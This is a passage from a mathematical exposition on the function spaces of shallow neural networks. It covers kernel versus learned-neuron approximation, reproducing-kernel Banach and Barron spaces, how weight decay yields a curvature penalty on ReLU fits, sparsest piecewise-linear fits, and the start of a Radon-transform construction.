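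When the target is a single neuron σ(w*·x) with ‖w*‖ = 1, a model with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) frozen random neurons leaves an error equal to the part of σ that polynomials of degree ℓ cannot express. This error is the same for every direction of w*. For the ReLU, the mean square of the target is 0.5. The error is about 0.091 with between d and d² random neurons, and about 0.011 with between d² and d³. In 100 dimensions, a million random neurons would leave roughly 2% of the target unexplained. The error falls in steps as the number of neurons passes each power of d, but it doesn't reach zero for any fixed power. A network that trains its hidden weights needs only one neuron and, according to *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021), about d log d examples.

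The 2021 paper also explains why kernel methods still do well on some image data. Suppose the target depends on only d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs vary r times as much along those directions as along the others. The relevant dimension for a kernel method is then the larger of d₀ and d/r². If d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and the inputs vary equally in all directions (r = 1), this dimension is 1,024, and learning a quadratic function with a kernel method takes about a million examples. If r = 8, the dimension is 16, and a few hundred to a thousand examples are enough. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, shallow networks, random features and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. When Ghorbani and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the images, which made the inputs vary more evenly across directions, the kernel methods lost accuracy much faster than the trained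 networks.

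## Learned neurons: the Banach space of an activation

When training also moves the hidden weights, the distribution of the neurons becomes part of what the network learns. As before, we write ξ = (w, b) for a neuron's parameters, κ(x, ξ) = σ(w·x − b) for its output, and a shallow network of any width as

f(x) = ∫ κ(x, ξ) dμ(ξ)

for some signed measure μ over the parameters. The output depends on the hidden weights in a complicated way, but it depends linearly on μ. Moving a neuron means removing mass from one point of the parameter space and adding it at another. The functions of this form are therefore a vector space, and fitting them to data under a convex loss is a convex problem in μ. We write ‖f‖ for the variation norm, the least total variation that represents f.

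Take the function f(x) = x on the interval from −1 to 1, and ReLU neurons with w = 1 or w = −1 and thresholds between −2 and 2. Many networks give this function, for example:

| Network | Total variation |
|---|---|
| 2(x + 1)₊ − (x + 2)₊ | 3 |
| (x)₊ − (−x)₊ | 2 |
| ½(x + 1)₊ − ½(1 − x)₊ | 1 |

Each neuron has slope at most 1 in absolute value, so a measure with total variation M produces slopes of at most M. Since f has slope 1, any measure that represents it has total variation at least 1. Hence ‖f‖ = 1.

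### Continuous evaluation without an inner product

A reproducing-kernel Banach space (RKBS) is a Banach space of functions in which every point x has a constant C_x such that |f(x)| ≤ C_x‖f‖ for all f in the space. An RKHS is the special case where the space is Hilbert. Zhang, Xu and Zhang introduced RKBSs in 2009 and required them to be reflexive, meaning that the space coincides with the dual of its dual (the dual is the space of continuous linear maps to the real numbers). The spaces of neural networks are generally not reflexive, so *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2021) drops that condition.

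The integral formula gives an RKBS if, for each x, there is a constant C_x such that |κ(x, ξ)| ≤ C_x for every ξ. Then |f(x)| is at most C_x times the total variation of any measure that represents f, and so at most C_x‖f‖. A sigmoid meets this condition with C_x = 1, but the ReLU does not, even with ‖w‖ = 1, because (w·x − b)₊ grows without bound as b → −∞.

Bartolucci and colleagues therefore multiply each neuron by a positive factor β(ξ) that shrinks for extreme parameters:

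f(x) = ∫ κ(x, ξ) β(ξ) dμ(ξ).

For the ReLU with ‖w‖ = 1, one of their choices is β = 1/(1 + b²). Every finite network is still in the space, since a larger output weight can make up for the factor. But a neuron with output weight a now contributes |a|(1 + b²) to the total variation, which is ten times as much at b = 3 as at b = 0. The norm therefore depends on how we scale the neurons as well as on the activation.

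### Variation space, Barron space and F1

In the plane, the unit ball of the l1 norm is a diamond, the convex hull of (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*, build a unit ball out of neurons in the same way. They start with a bounded set of functions called the dictionary, here the normalised neurons h. They form all finite sums Σ a_j h_j with Σ|a_j| ≤ 1 and add the limits of such sums in L². The norm of f is the smallest factor by which this set must be scaled to contain f, and the variation space consists of the functions with finite norm. So ‖f‖ ≤ M exactly when networks of any width with Σ|a_j| ≤ M can approximate f arbitrarily well in L². Ongie and Parhi similarly extend representation costs to limits for general parametric models, and call the result the model's native space.

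This norm also limits how many neurons a good approximation needs. Let μ be a measure that represents f with total variation M = ‖f‖. Draw n neurons at random with probabilities proportional to |μ|, and give each the output weight M/n or −M/n, according to the sign of μ there. The average of such random networks is f, and their mean squared error is at most M²C²/n, where C is the largest L² norm of a neuron. At least one network with n neurons therefore has error at most MC/√n, a result that Siegel and Xu credit to Maurey. With M = C = 1, a hundred neurons are enough for an error of at most 0.1 in any input dimension. The dimension can still matter through M, which may grow quickly with d for a family of targets.

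Siegel and Xu prove that the convex hull and the integral give the same norm if the dictionary is compact. On a bounded domain, ReLU neurons with ‖w‖ = 1 and thresholds in a bounded interval form a compact dictionary. The two norms can differ for sigmoid neurons with unlimited weights, which do not form a compact dictionary. As r grows, σ(rx₁) approaches a step function in L², so the step function belongs to the closed convex hull and its convex hull norm is at most 1. But an integral of sigmoids against a finite measure is always continuous, so no such measure represents the step function, and its integral norm is infinite.

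Weinan E and colleagues introduced Barron space, which represents a function by a probability distribution over all the weights (a, w, b) of a neuron. For the ReLU, the Barron norm of a function f is the smallest expected value of |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|) among the distributions that produce f, where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of w. *Duality for Neural Networks through Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Spek, Heeringa and colleagues, 2022) shows that this space is an integral RKBS. Since a ReLU neuron scales with its weights, we can rescale each neuron's w and b so that ‖w‖₁ + |b| = 1, and the Barron norm becomes the least total variation. Bach calls the space with this norm F1, where the 1 alludes to the l1 norm.

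For the ReLU on a bounded domain, all these spaces contain the same functions, but their norms can differ because they scale the weights differently. Siegel and Xu measure w by its Euclidean length, while the Barron norm uses ‖w‖₁, which is up to √d times as large. In 100 dimensions, for example, a weight of length 1 spread evenly over all coordinates has ‖w‖₁ = 10. Up to constants, √d is also the largest possible ratio between a function's two norms. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) also describes the variation and Barron spaces on a ball as essentially equivalent for powers of the ReLU. For an activation that does not scale with its weights, such as the sigmoid, the range of weights and the factor β can change the space itself, as the step function shows.

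The name Barron is also used for an older class of functions. In 1993 Andrew Barron studied functions whose Fourier transform satisfies ∫ (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂(ω)| dω < ∞. Siegel and Xu prove that this integral, minimised over all extensions of f beyond the domain, is also a variation norm, but for a dictionary of waves divided by (1 + |ω|)^s. For s = 2, the ReLU variation space is strictly larger than the Fourier class, according to *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023). For example, a single ReLU neuron is in the variation space but not in the Fourier class, because it has a kink and every function in the Fourier class has continuous second derivatives.

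### The Hilbert space inside the Banach space

Frozen neurons drawn from a distribution π, with output weights a(ξ), give the same integral with the measure a·π. This measure has total variation E|a|, while the function's squared Hilbert norm is the smallest E[a²] over all weights a that represent it. Because E|a| ≤ √E[a²], every function in the Hilbert space, which Bach calls F2, is also in F1, and its F1 norm is at most its F2 norm. The inclusion is usually strict, because F2 often lacks the single neurons that F1 always contains.

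Spek and colleagues show that F1 is the union of the Hilbert spaces for all distributions π, and that the F1 norm of f is the smallest of its norms in those spaces.

| Probability of κ₁ and κ₂ | Coefficients a | E\|a\| | √E[a²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 300 and −2.02 | 5 | 30.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 and −4 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5 and −5 | 5 | 5 |

The best distribution samples each neuron in proportion to its contribution to the total variation. All coefficients then have the same absolute value, so their mean absolute value equals their root mean square. The same construction works for any measure. A network that learns its hidden weights can thus adapt its kernel to the target, while a random-feature model has a fixed kernel.

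Whether the Banach space F1 contains a Hilbert space or lies inside it depends on which Hilbert space we compare. Bartolucci and colleagues consider a network of Gaussian bumps κ(x, ξ), where ξ is the centre of a bump and κ is itself a reproducing kernel. Each bump has norm 1 in the RKHS of κ, so by the triangle inequality Σ a_k κ(·, ξ_k) has norm at most Σ|a_k|, and F1 lies inside this RKHS. The space F2 of randomly placed bumps is a different Hilbert space, with kernel ∫ κ(x, ξ) κ(x′, ξ) dπ(ξ), and it lies inside F1.

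### The paired space of functions of the parameters

The definition of an RKBS contains no kernel. In a Hilbert space, Riesz's theorem turns evaluation at x into an element k_x of the same space, but a Banach space has no such theorem. Spek and colleagues recover a kernel by adding a second space G, whose elements are functions of the neuron's parameters instead of the input:

g(ξ) = ∫ κ(x, ξ) dρ(x),

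where ρ is a signed measure over inputs. The norm of g is the supremum of |g(ξ)|. If f comes from μ and g from ρ, their pairing is

⟨f, g⟩ = ∫∫ κ(x, ξ) dρ(x) dμ(ξ),

which equals both ∫ f dρ and ∫ g dμ. If ρ is a unit mass at x, then g = κ(x, ·) and ⟨f, g⟩ = f(x). If μ is a unit mass at ξ, then f = κ(·, ξ) and ⟨f, g⟩ = g(ξ). So the neuron κ is the reproducing kernel of the pair, with an input as one argument and a parameter as the other.

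Spek and colleagues prove that F1 is the dual of G when κ is continuous and tends to zero at infinity. G is not always the dual of F1, because F1 can have continuous linear functionals that do not come from G.

The pairing gives lower bounds on the norm, because ⟨f, g⟩ ≤ ‖f‖ whenever |g(ξ)| ≤ 1 for all ξ. For example, suppose the data are f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1, with the ReLU neurons from the first example. Placing mass −½ at x = −1 and ½ at x = 1 gives g(ξ) = ½κ(1, ξ) − ½κ(−1, ξ). Each neuron has slopes of size at most 1, so it changes by at most 2 between −1 and 1, and therefore |g| ≤ 1. Every function that fits the data then has norm at least ½·1 − ½·(−1) = 1, and f(x) = x is a fit of smallest norm.

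The function g also restricts which neurons a smallest fit can use. The norm equals ∫ g dμ only if g is 1 wherever μ has positive mass and −1 wherever it has negative mass. In the example, this leaves only neurons that are active on the whole interval, such as (x + 1)₊ with a positive weight and (1 − x)₊ with a negative weight.

A symmetric positive definite kernel determines a Hilbert space and its norm, but a neuron kernel can belong to more than one pair of RKBSs. Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025), in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, replace positive definiteness with the condition |κ(x, ξ)| ≤ C(x)C′(ξ) and prove that every kernel satisfying it belongs to some pair of RKBSs. Their proof uses a weighted maximum of |f(x)| as the norm instead of the total variation. With sigmoid neurons and inputs from a closed, bounded region, the maximum norm leads to the space of all continuous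 functions, which is much larger than F1. The total variation norm is therefore a separate choice from the kernel, and it corresponds to an l1 penalty on the output weights.

### At most N neurons

Consider the problem of minimising

(1/N) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + ‖f‖

over the whole space, where L is a convex loss that grows without bound as the prediction moves away in either direction. Bartolucci and colleagues prove that if κ(x, ξ)β(ξ) is continuous in ξ and tends to zero at infinity for every x, the problem has a solution of the form Σ α_k κ(x, ξ_k) with at most N neurons. An infinitely wide network can therefore do no better on this problem than one with as many neurons as data points.

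This follows from the shape of the unit ball. An extreme point of a convex set is one that is not the midpoint of two other points in the set, like a corner of a diamond. In the set of measures with total variation at most 1, the extreme points are the unit masses at single neurons and their negatives. Any other measure in the set is a weighted average of different measures in the set. For instance, a mass of 0.6 at one neuron and −0.4 at another is the average of a positive unit mass at the first, with weight 0.6, and a negative unit mass at the second, with weight 0.4.

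Let f be a solution with norm M, and let κ include the factor β. The values of f at the data form a point z in N-dimensional space, and each neuron ξ gives a point (κ(x₁, ξ), …, κ(x_N, ξ)) in the same space. Since f has norm M, z lies in the convex hull of these points and their negatives, enlarged by the factor M. It lies on the boundary, because otherwise some function with a smaller norm would have the same values at the data. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point in a convex hull in N dimensions is a weighted average of at most N + 1 of the original points, and on the boundary N are enough. A combination of these N neurons therefore reproduces z with total variation M, so it is also a solution.

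The bound is sharp in the example with two data points. One ReLU neuron with an output weight never changes sign, so it can't take both −1 and 1, and fitting the data takes two neurons.

The proof gives one sparse solution, but there may be others with more neurons. With the step function and a single example (x₁, y₁), any neuron that is active at x₁ and has output weight y₁ fits the example with the smallest possible norm, |y₁|. So does any average of such neurons, including an average over infinitely many.

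The theorem is also less useful for computation than its Hilbert counterpart. In kernel ridge regression only the coefficients are unknown, and they can be found by solving a linear system. Here the positions ξ_k are unknown too, and Heeringa and colleagues point out that the finite problem is not convex. Even in the network of Gaussian bumps, the centres do not have to be data points. Bartolucci and colleagues see the result's value as mainly conceptual, since it gives an upper limit on the width a network needs.

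### Neurons that escape to infinity

Without the condition that the neurons tend to zero for extreme parameters, a solution may not exist. Take sigmoid neurons with unlimited thresholds and β = 1, and look for the function of smallest norm with f(x₁) = 1. A sigmoid's output is always below 1, so the total variation must exceed 1. With b = −10 it need only be about 1.00005, and more negative thresholds bring it as close to 1 as we like, but no measure reaches 1. The neurons in this sequence approach the constant function 1. This limit lies in the closed convex hull, but every measure that represents it has a total variation above 1. If β vanishes at infinity, extreme neurons need larger weights, which increases the norm, and a solution exists again, though it depends on β.

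For the ReLU, unlimited thresholds cause a different problem. On the interval from −1 to 1, the constant function 1 equals (x + B)₊/(2B) + (B − x)₊/(2B) for any B ≥ 1, with total variation 1/B. Since B can be as large as we like, the constant has norm zero, and the norm is only a seminorm. For the power (t)₊^p, Siegel and Xu note that all polynomials of degree up to p − 1 have norm zero for the same reason. They avoid the problem by limiting the thresholds to a bounded interval slightly larger than the domain needs.

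The proof of Spek and colleagues for activations that do not scale like the ReLU has a gap of this kind. They divide each neuron by 1 + ‖w‖₁ + |b| and state that the result tends to zero at infinity if the activation grows at most linearly. But for softplus, log(1 + e^t), a smooth version of the ReLU, the ratio log(1 + e^b)/(1 + b) tends to 1 as b → ∞ (with w = 0 and the threshold added instead of subtracted). The equality with the Barron norm still holds because it only requires a change of measure. The duality with G requires a bound on the weights or a divisor that grows faster.

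Siegel and Xu prove that, for a broad class of activations on a bounded domain, the variation space is finite-dimensional exactly when the activation is a polynomial. All norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so for polynomial activations F1 and a sufficiently rich F2 contain the same functions.

### Why continuous evaluation is not enough

Continuous evaluation at every point guarantees a kernel and the classical representer theorem in a Hilbert space, but it does not guarantee either in a Banach space. De la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco (2026), in *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks*, give the example of the continuous functions on the real line that tend to zero at infinity, with the maximum of |f(x)| as the norm. Evaluation is continuous, since |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖, but the unit ball has no extreme points. For any f with norm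 1, we can choose a region far out where |f| is below ¼ and place a bump g of height ¼ there. Then f is the midpoint of f + g and f − g, which both have norm 1.

By the theorems of Banach–Alaoglu and Krein–Milman, the unit ball of a dual Banach space has extreme points. The unit ball of this space has none, so the space is not a dual, and the argument that led to at most N neurons does not apply. The norm is also poorly suited to learning. If the only condition is f(0) = 1, every function in the space that satisfies it and stays between −1 and 1 has the smallest possible norm.

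De la Higuera and colleagues call an RKBS "featured" if it is the dual of a Banach space of functions and evaluation at each x corresponds to an element of that space. Bartolucci and colleagues prove that every RKBS has a feature map, but this is a weaker property because the map may take its values in the larger dual space. The network spaces above are featured whenever κβ tends to zero at infinity. They are the dual of the completion of G, and evaluation at x corresponds to the function κ(x, ·) multiplied by β.

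Even in a featured space, a finite solution may not exist. When the space paired with it is also an RKBS, as G is, de la Higuera and colleagues show that a finite combination f = Σ β_j κ(·, ξ_j) that fits the data has the smallest norm if and only if there are coefficients α_i for which Σ α_i κ(x_i, ·) has norm at most 1 and Σ α_i y_i = ‖f‖. In the two-point example, −½ and ½ are such coefficients.

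### Several outputs

Many networks return a list of numbers, such as one score for each class of image. *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators* (Dummer, Heeringa and Iglesias, 2025) keeps the formula f(x) = ∫ κ(x, ξ) dμ(ξ) but lets the measure take vectors as values. Each neuron then has a vector a_k of output weights, and the total variation is Σ‖a_k‖. If ‖a_k‖ is the ordinary length, a neuron that feeds two outputs with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the total variation. Two separate neurons, one for each output, would add 7, so a network has a smaller norm when its outputs share neurons. The extreme points are now unit vectors placed at single neurons. With m outputs, the data impose Nm conditions, and the argument from Carathéodory's theorem gives a solution with at most Nm neurons.

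Most earlier kernels for vector outputs required the parameters to come from the same set as the inputs, which excludes neural networks. Dummer and colleagues remove this restriction and also allow outputs in an infinite-dimensional Banach space, which covers networks that output a function, such as the solution of a differential equation. They prove representer theorems for shallow networks with several outputs and for two architectures that output functions, DeepONets and hypernetworks.

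## What the ReLU norm measures: weight decay and curvature

For the ReLU, penalising the sum of squared weights during training, as weight decay does, amounts to penalising the variation norm of the function. For functions of one input, this norm is essentially the total amount by which the slope changes, ∫ |f″(x)| dx. The Hilbert norm of frozen neurons with evenly spread kinks was ∫ f″(x)² dx. Replacing the square with an absolute value changes which functions fit a data set best.

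### From squared weights to absolute values

With weight decay as the penalty, the representation cost R(f) is the smallest value of

½ Σ (a_k² + ‖w_k‖²)

over all shallow ReLU networks, of any width, that equal f. The sum leaves out the thresholds b_k, as weight decay often does in practice. To include limits of finite networks, such as x²/2, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, consider networks that stay within ε of f everywhere and define the cost as the limit of the smallest sum as ε goes to zero. They also let the network add a constant free of charge. The same definition works for several inputs, as in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019), and for deeper networks, as in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024).

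Rescaling a ReLU neuron from (a, w, b) to (a/t, tw, tb), with t > 0, leaves its function unchanged, but its share of the sum becomes

½ (a²/t² + t²‖w‖²).

For any p and q, ½(p² + q²) is at least pq, because the difference is ½(p − q)². With p = |a|/t and q = t‖w‖, pq equals |a|‖w‖ for every t. So the neuron's smallest possible share is |a|‖w‖, reached when |a|/t = t‖w‖. For example, the weights a = 8 and w = 2 contribute 34. Rescaling with t = 2 gives a = 4 and w = 4, which contribute 16 = 8·2.

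The best rescaling therefore reduces the penalty Σ (a_k² + ‖w_k‖²) to 2 Σ |a_k|‖w_k‖. Rescaling every w_k to length 1 does not change Σ |a_k|‖w_k‖, which then equals Σ |a_k|, the l1 norm of the output weights. The smallest value of this norm over all networks that produce f is the variation norm of f for neurons with ‖w‖ = 1. Adding λ Σ (a_k² + ‖w_k‖²) to the training loss thus has the same effect on the function as adding 2λ times its variation norm.

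Savarese and colleagues note that the two penalties also lead to the same minimum at finite width if the network has at least N + 1 neurons. Weight decay selects among rescaled copies of the same network. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) uses it to select, from all weights that minimise a loss, those with the smallest sum of squares.

### The cost of a function of one input

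For functions of a single input, Savarese and colleagues proved that

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. At a kink, f″ is an impulse, and the integral counts the absolute change of slope there.

The first term comes from the changes in slope at the kinks. In a network with ‖w‖ = 1, a neuron with its kink at t is either (x − t)₊, active to the right of t, or (t − x)₊, active to the left. Let their output weights be p and q. Each neuron's slope rises by 1 as x passes t, so the slope of f changes by p + q there. The two neurons add |p| + |q| to the weight penalty, which is at least |p + q|. Summing over all the kinks shows that the total penalty is at least ∫ |f″|.

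The second term comes from the slopes at the two ends of the line. Far to the right, only the neurons of the first kind are active, so the slope is Σ p. Far to the left, only the others are active, so the slope is −Σ q. The two slopes add up to Σ p − Σ q, and the absolute value of this sum can't exceed the cost either.

We can always attain the larger of the two bounds. At each kink, we can shift weight from one neuron to the other while keeping p + q fixed. This changes f only by a linear function, because (x − t)₊ − (t − x)₊ = x − t, and it leaves |p| + |q| unchanged as long as p and q keep the same sign. If such shifts can produce the linear part of f, the sum of |p| + |q| over all kinks is ∫ |f″|. Otherwise the network needs extra weight, and the sum equals the second bound.

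A triangle that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2 is the network

(x)₊ − 2(x − 1)₊ + (x − 2)₊.

Its slope changes by 1, −2 and 1, and both outer slopes are zero, so it costs 4. A single neuron (x)₊ costs 1. The function f(x) = x has no curvature at all, but its outer slopes add up to 2, so it costs 2 on the whole line. (On the interval from −1 to 1 its norm was only 1, because one neuron that is active throughout the interval can supply half of the function without producing a kink there.)

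Many papers remove the second term by adding an unpenalised linear function a₀x + b₀, called a skip connection, to the network. The penalty is then exactly ∫ |f″|, a seminorm that is zero for every straight line. Unser (2023), in *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform*, points out that such a seminorm leaves an ambiguity. The functions (x − t)₊, ½|x − t| and x + (x − t)₊ have the same second derivative, so the seminorm is 1 for each and cannot determine which one a network should implement. The formula of Savarese and colleagues gives 1 for the first two and 3 for the third.

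### Equal cost, different functions

Suppose the data are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Any function that fits them has an average slope of 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two. Its slope must therefore be at most 0 somewhere and at least 2 somewhere else, so its norm is at least 2. Joining the points with straight lines gives (x − 1)₊ + (x − 2)₊, which has norm 2. The function 2(x − 1.5)₊ also has norm 2 and fits the data with a single neuron.

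There are infinitely many other solutions. One is zero up to x = 1, equals (x − 1)² between 1 and 2, and continues as the line 2x − 3. Its slope also rises from 0 to 2, but gradually, which takes infinitely many neurons. The norm is the same because it depends on the total change in slope, not on whether the change is sudden or gradual. Every solution follows the straight lines outside the interval from 1 to 2. Inside the interval it is convex, so its graph stays within the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1).

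The squared penalty ∫ f″² has only one minimiser, the cubic spline. On these data, the spline's second derivative rises from 0 to 1.2 over the first interval, stays at 1.2 over the second and falls back to 0 over the third.

| Fit | Value at x = 1.5 | ReLU cost | ∫ f″² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 1)₊ + (x − 2)₊ | 0.5 | 2 | infinite |
| 2(x − 1.5)₊ | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| Quadratic between 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
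| Cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The cubic spline bends on all three intervals and dips slightly below zero between the first two data points, which adds to its total change of slope. The squared penalty ∫ f″² is infinite for the piecewise linear fits, because it grows without bound as a fixed change of slope happens over a shorter and shorter interval.

Savarese and colleagues observed the same non-uniqueness in trained networks. They fitted one network with 20 hidden neurons and another with 100 to ten points, using a weight decay of 0.00001. Both networks reached the smallest possible cost of 4.35, but they computed different functions. In one region, one network's slope changed abruptly while the other's changed gradually.

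### Finding the fit with the fewest kinks

The penalty ∫ |f″| predates its connection to neural networks. Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, trace it to work on splines in the 1970s. Earlier authors had shown that joining the data points with straight lines always gives a minimiser, and Debarre and colleagues described all the others. The minimiser is unique exactly when no two neighbouring changes of slope in the joined-up curve have the same sign. Otherwise, there are infinitely many. For the data (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1), the changes are −2 and 2, so the minimiser is unique.

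Their method for finding a solution with the fewest kinks merges kinks in pairs. Take two neighbouring kinks at t₁ and t₂ with slope changes c₁ and c₂ of the same sign, and replace them with one kink of slope change c₁ + c₂ at the weighted average

t = (c₁t₁ + c₂t₂)/(c₁ + c₂).

The function stays the same to the left of t₁ and to the right of t₂, so it still fits the data, and the penalty is still |c₁| + |c₂|. In the four-point example, two kinks at x = 1 and x = 2, each with a slope change of 1, become one kink at x = 1.5 with a slope change of 2.

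Fitting a run of r neighbouring slope changes with the same sign takes a minimum of r/2 kinks, rounded up. If three neighbouring data points are not on a line, any piecewise linear fit has a kink of the right sign between the outer two. Taking every other point of the run as the middle point gives intervals that do not overlap, so each needs its own kink. If r is odd and at least 3, infinitely many fits have the fewest kinks, because one kink can move within some range and its position determines the others.

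With noisy data, an exact fit is usually undesirable, and the problem becomes

minimise Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ ∫ |f″(x)| dx.

This problem can have many solutions, but Debarre and colleagues prove that they all take the same values z_i at the data points. The z_i minimise Σ (z_i − y_i)² plus λ times the sum of the absolute slope changes of the piecewise-linear function through the points (x_i, z_i). This is a standard finite l1 problem. Merging kinks in this function gives a sparsest solution in time proportional to the number of points. Above a certain λ, the result is the ordinary least-squares line. One can therefore choose λ by comparing the number of kinks with the error on the data.

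Weight decay as we have defined it doesn't perform this second step. It gives the function the smallest possible total change of slope, but it doesn't favor one kink over infinitely many with the same total.

### When the penalty includes the thresholds

This indifference disappears if weight decay also applies to the thresholds, which most papers call biases. The sum of squares is then ½ Σ (a_k² + w_k² + b_k²), and the same rescaling argument gives |a_k|√(w_k² + b_k²) for each neuron. A neuron with slope change c and its kink at t = b/w therefore costs |c|√(1 + t²). For networks with a free linear part, Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved that the representation cost is

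∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

In the four-point example, the two-kink fit now costs √2 + √5 ≈ 3.650, the fit with a quadratic piece about 3.620, and the one-kink fit 2√3.25 ≈ 3.606. To see why, a kink can be drawn as an arrow in the plane with coordinates (c, ct), whose length is the kink's cost. Merging two kinks adds their arrows. Since the arrows point in different directions, the triangle inequality implies that their sum is shorter than their combined lengths, so the merged kink costs less.

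Boursier and Flammarion show that only one exact fit minimizes this penalty. That fit also has the fewest possible kinks, unless six or more consecutive data points lie on a strictly convex or concave stretch of the curve that joins the data with straight lines. In those stretches, the minimum-penalty fit can have extra kinks, because merging kinks on opposite sides of a data point would change the fit's value at that point. For random data with 35 points in a convex stretch, the minimum-penalty fit rarely had the fewest possible kinks. It appeared that it could have close to 34, while 17 were enough.

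Suitable lp penalties, which are not norms, give the sparsest fit for any data. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof of this by Nakhleh and Nowak. With p = ½, for example, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the two-kink fit and √2 for the one-kink fit.

The factor √(1 + x²) also makes the penalty depend on where the data lie. If we move the four points 100 units to the right, the penalties for the one-kink and two-kink fits are both about 203 and differ by less than a millionth. The preference for a single kink still exists in theory but is far too weak to affect ordinary training.

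In an experiment on data near zero, Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 200 hidden neurons with and without a penalty on the thresholds. With the penalty, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Many neurons were still active, but they had lined up in a few directions. Without the penalty, the kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth at one point where the sparse fit had a sharp corner. When the weights started very small, both versions gave sparse functions. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to gradient descent, whose implicit bias involves both thresholds and weights because it updates them in the same way.

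For classification, penalizing the thresholds has a simpler effect. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the network must satisfy y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 at every data point. Drabik and colleagues consider data sets on a line with at least three switches between labels, under a mild condition on where the switches lie. Without a penalty on the thresholds, a function has the smallest norm exactly when it passes through the nearest data point on each side of every switch and bends only within the groups of equal labels between switches, in the direction that keeps it on the correct side. Usually, infinitely many functions satisfy these conditions. With the penalty, the solution is unique and has exactly one kink in each of these groups, however many points the group contains.

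Drabik and colleagues also show that the free linear part can make the smallest-cost function easier to reach without changing which function that is. For the four examples (−2, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), the smallest cost without a penalty on the thresholds is 6. A network without the linear part can get stuck at stationary points with costs of 7 or 11, where no small change of its weights gives a first-order improvement. With the linear part, every stationary point is a global minimum. In experiments with a small weight decay, networks with the linear part consistently came close to the minimum. Without it, the best runs also reached the minimum, but the average run usually ended well above it.

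## From activation to operator: Unser's construction

For functions of one input, the second derivative turns each ReLU neuron into a point mass at its kink, and ∫ |f″| adds up the sizes of the point masses. Unser extends this idea to any number of inputs and to many activations. He finds an operator that turns a single neuron into a point mass, applies it to the whole function, and measures the result with a norm.

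With several inputs, the Laplacian Δ is not enough on its own. The Laplacian of a ridge function r(w·x) with ‖w‖ = 1 is r″(w·x), because the second derivative along axis i is w_i² r″(w·x) and the squares w_i² add up to 1. The Laplacian of the neuron (w·x − b)₊ is therefore δ(w·x − b), where δ is the unit impulse. This impulse is spread over the whole hyperplane w·x = b, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In two dimensions it has one unit of mass per unit length of an infinitely long line, so its total mass is infinite. The total variation of Δf is therefore infinite for any ReLU network f with a kink. The construction needs another step, taken from medical imaging, that shrinks each hyperplane to a point.

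### Projections, backprojections and a filter

The Radon transform of a function f is the function

(Rf)(w, b) = the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = b,

defined for every direction w of length 1 and every offset b. A CT scanner measures such integrals. Each X-ray loses intensity according to the material along its path, and the computer has to recover the image f from the line integrals Rf. For a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, with f = 1 inside and 0 outside, the integral is the length of a chord, 2√(1 − b²), in every direction.

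The pair (w, b) also describes a neuron with normalised weights, so Rf is a function on the space of neurons. Since (w, b) and (−w, −b) describe the same hyperplane, Rf takes the same value at both. Functions and measures with this symmetry are called even.

The backprojection R* goes the other way. It takes a function g of (w, b) and computes

(R*g)(x) = ∫ g(w, w·x) dw

over all directions w, which adds up the values that g assigns to the hyperplanes through x. Backprojection does not undo the Radon transform. In the plane, take f to be a unit mass at the origin. Then Rf is an impulse at b = 0 in every direction, and R*Rf is 2/‖x‖, a blur that spreads over the whole plane.

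The Fourier transform explains the blur. For a fixed direction w, the one-dimensional Fourier transform of Rf in b equals f̂ along the line through the origin in direction w, a fact called the Fourier-slice theorem. Backprojection adds up these lines of frequencies. They all pass through the origin, so they crowd together at low frequencies and thin out at high ones, with a density proportional to 1/|ω|^(d−1). The tomographic filter K corrects this by multiplying the frequency ω by

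c_d |ω|^(d−1), with c_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

K is the standard letter for this filter, and in this section it never means network width. In the plane, K multiplies each frequency by |ω|/(4π). Applying K after the backprojection reconstructs f exactly, so KR*Rf = f. The filter can also act on Rf before the backprojection, along the variable b for each direction separately, and this gives R*KRf = f.

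### A ridge becomes a point

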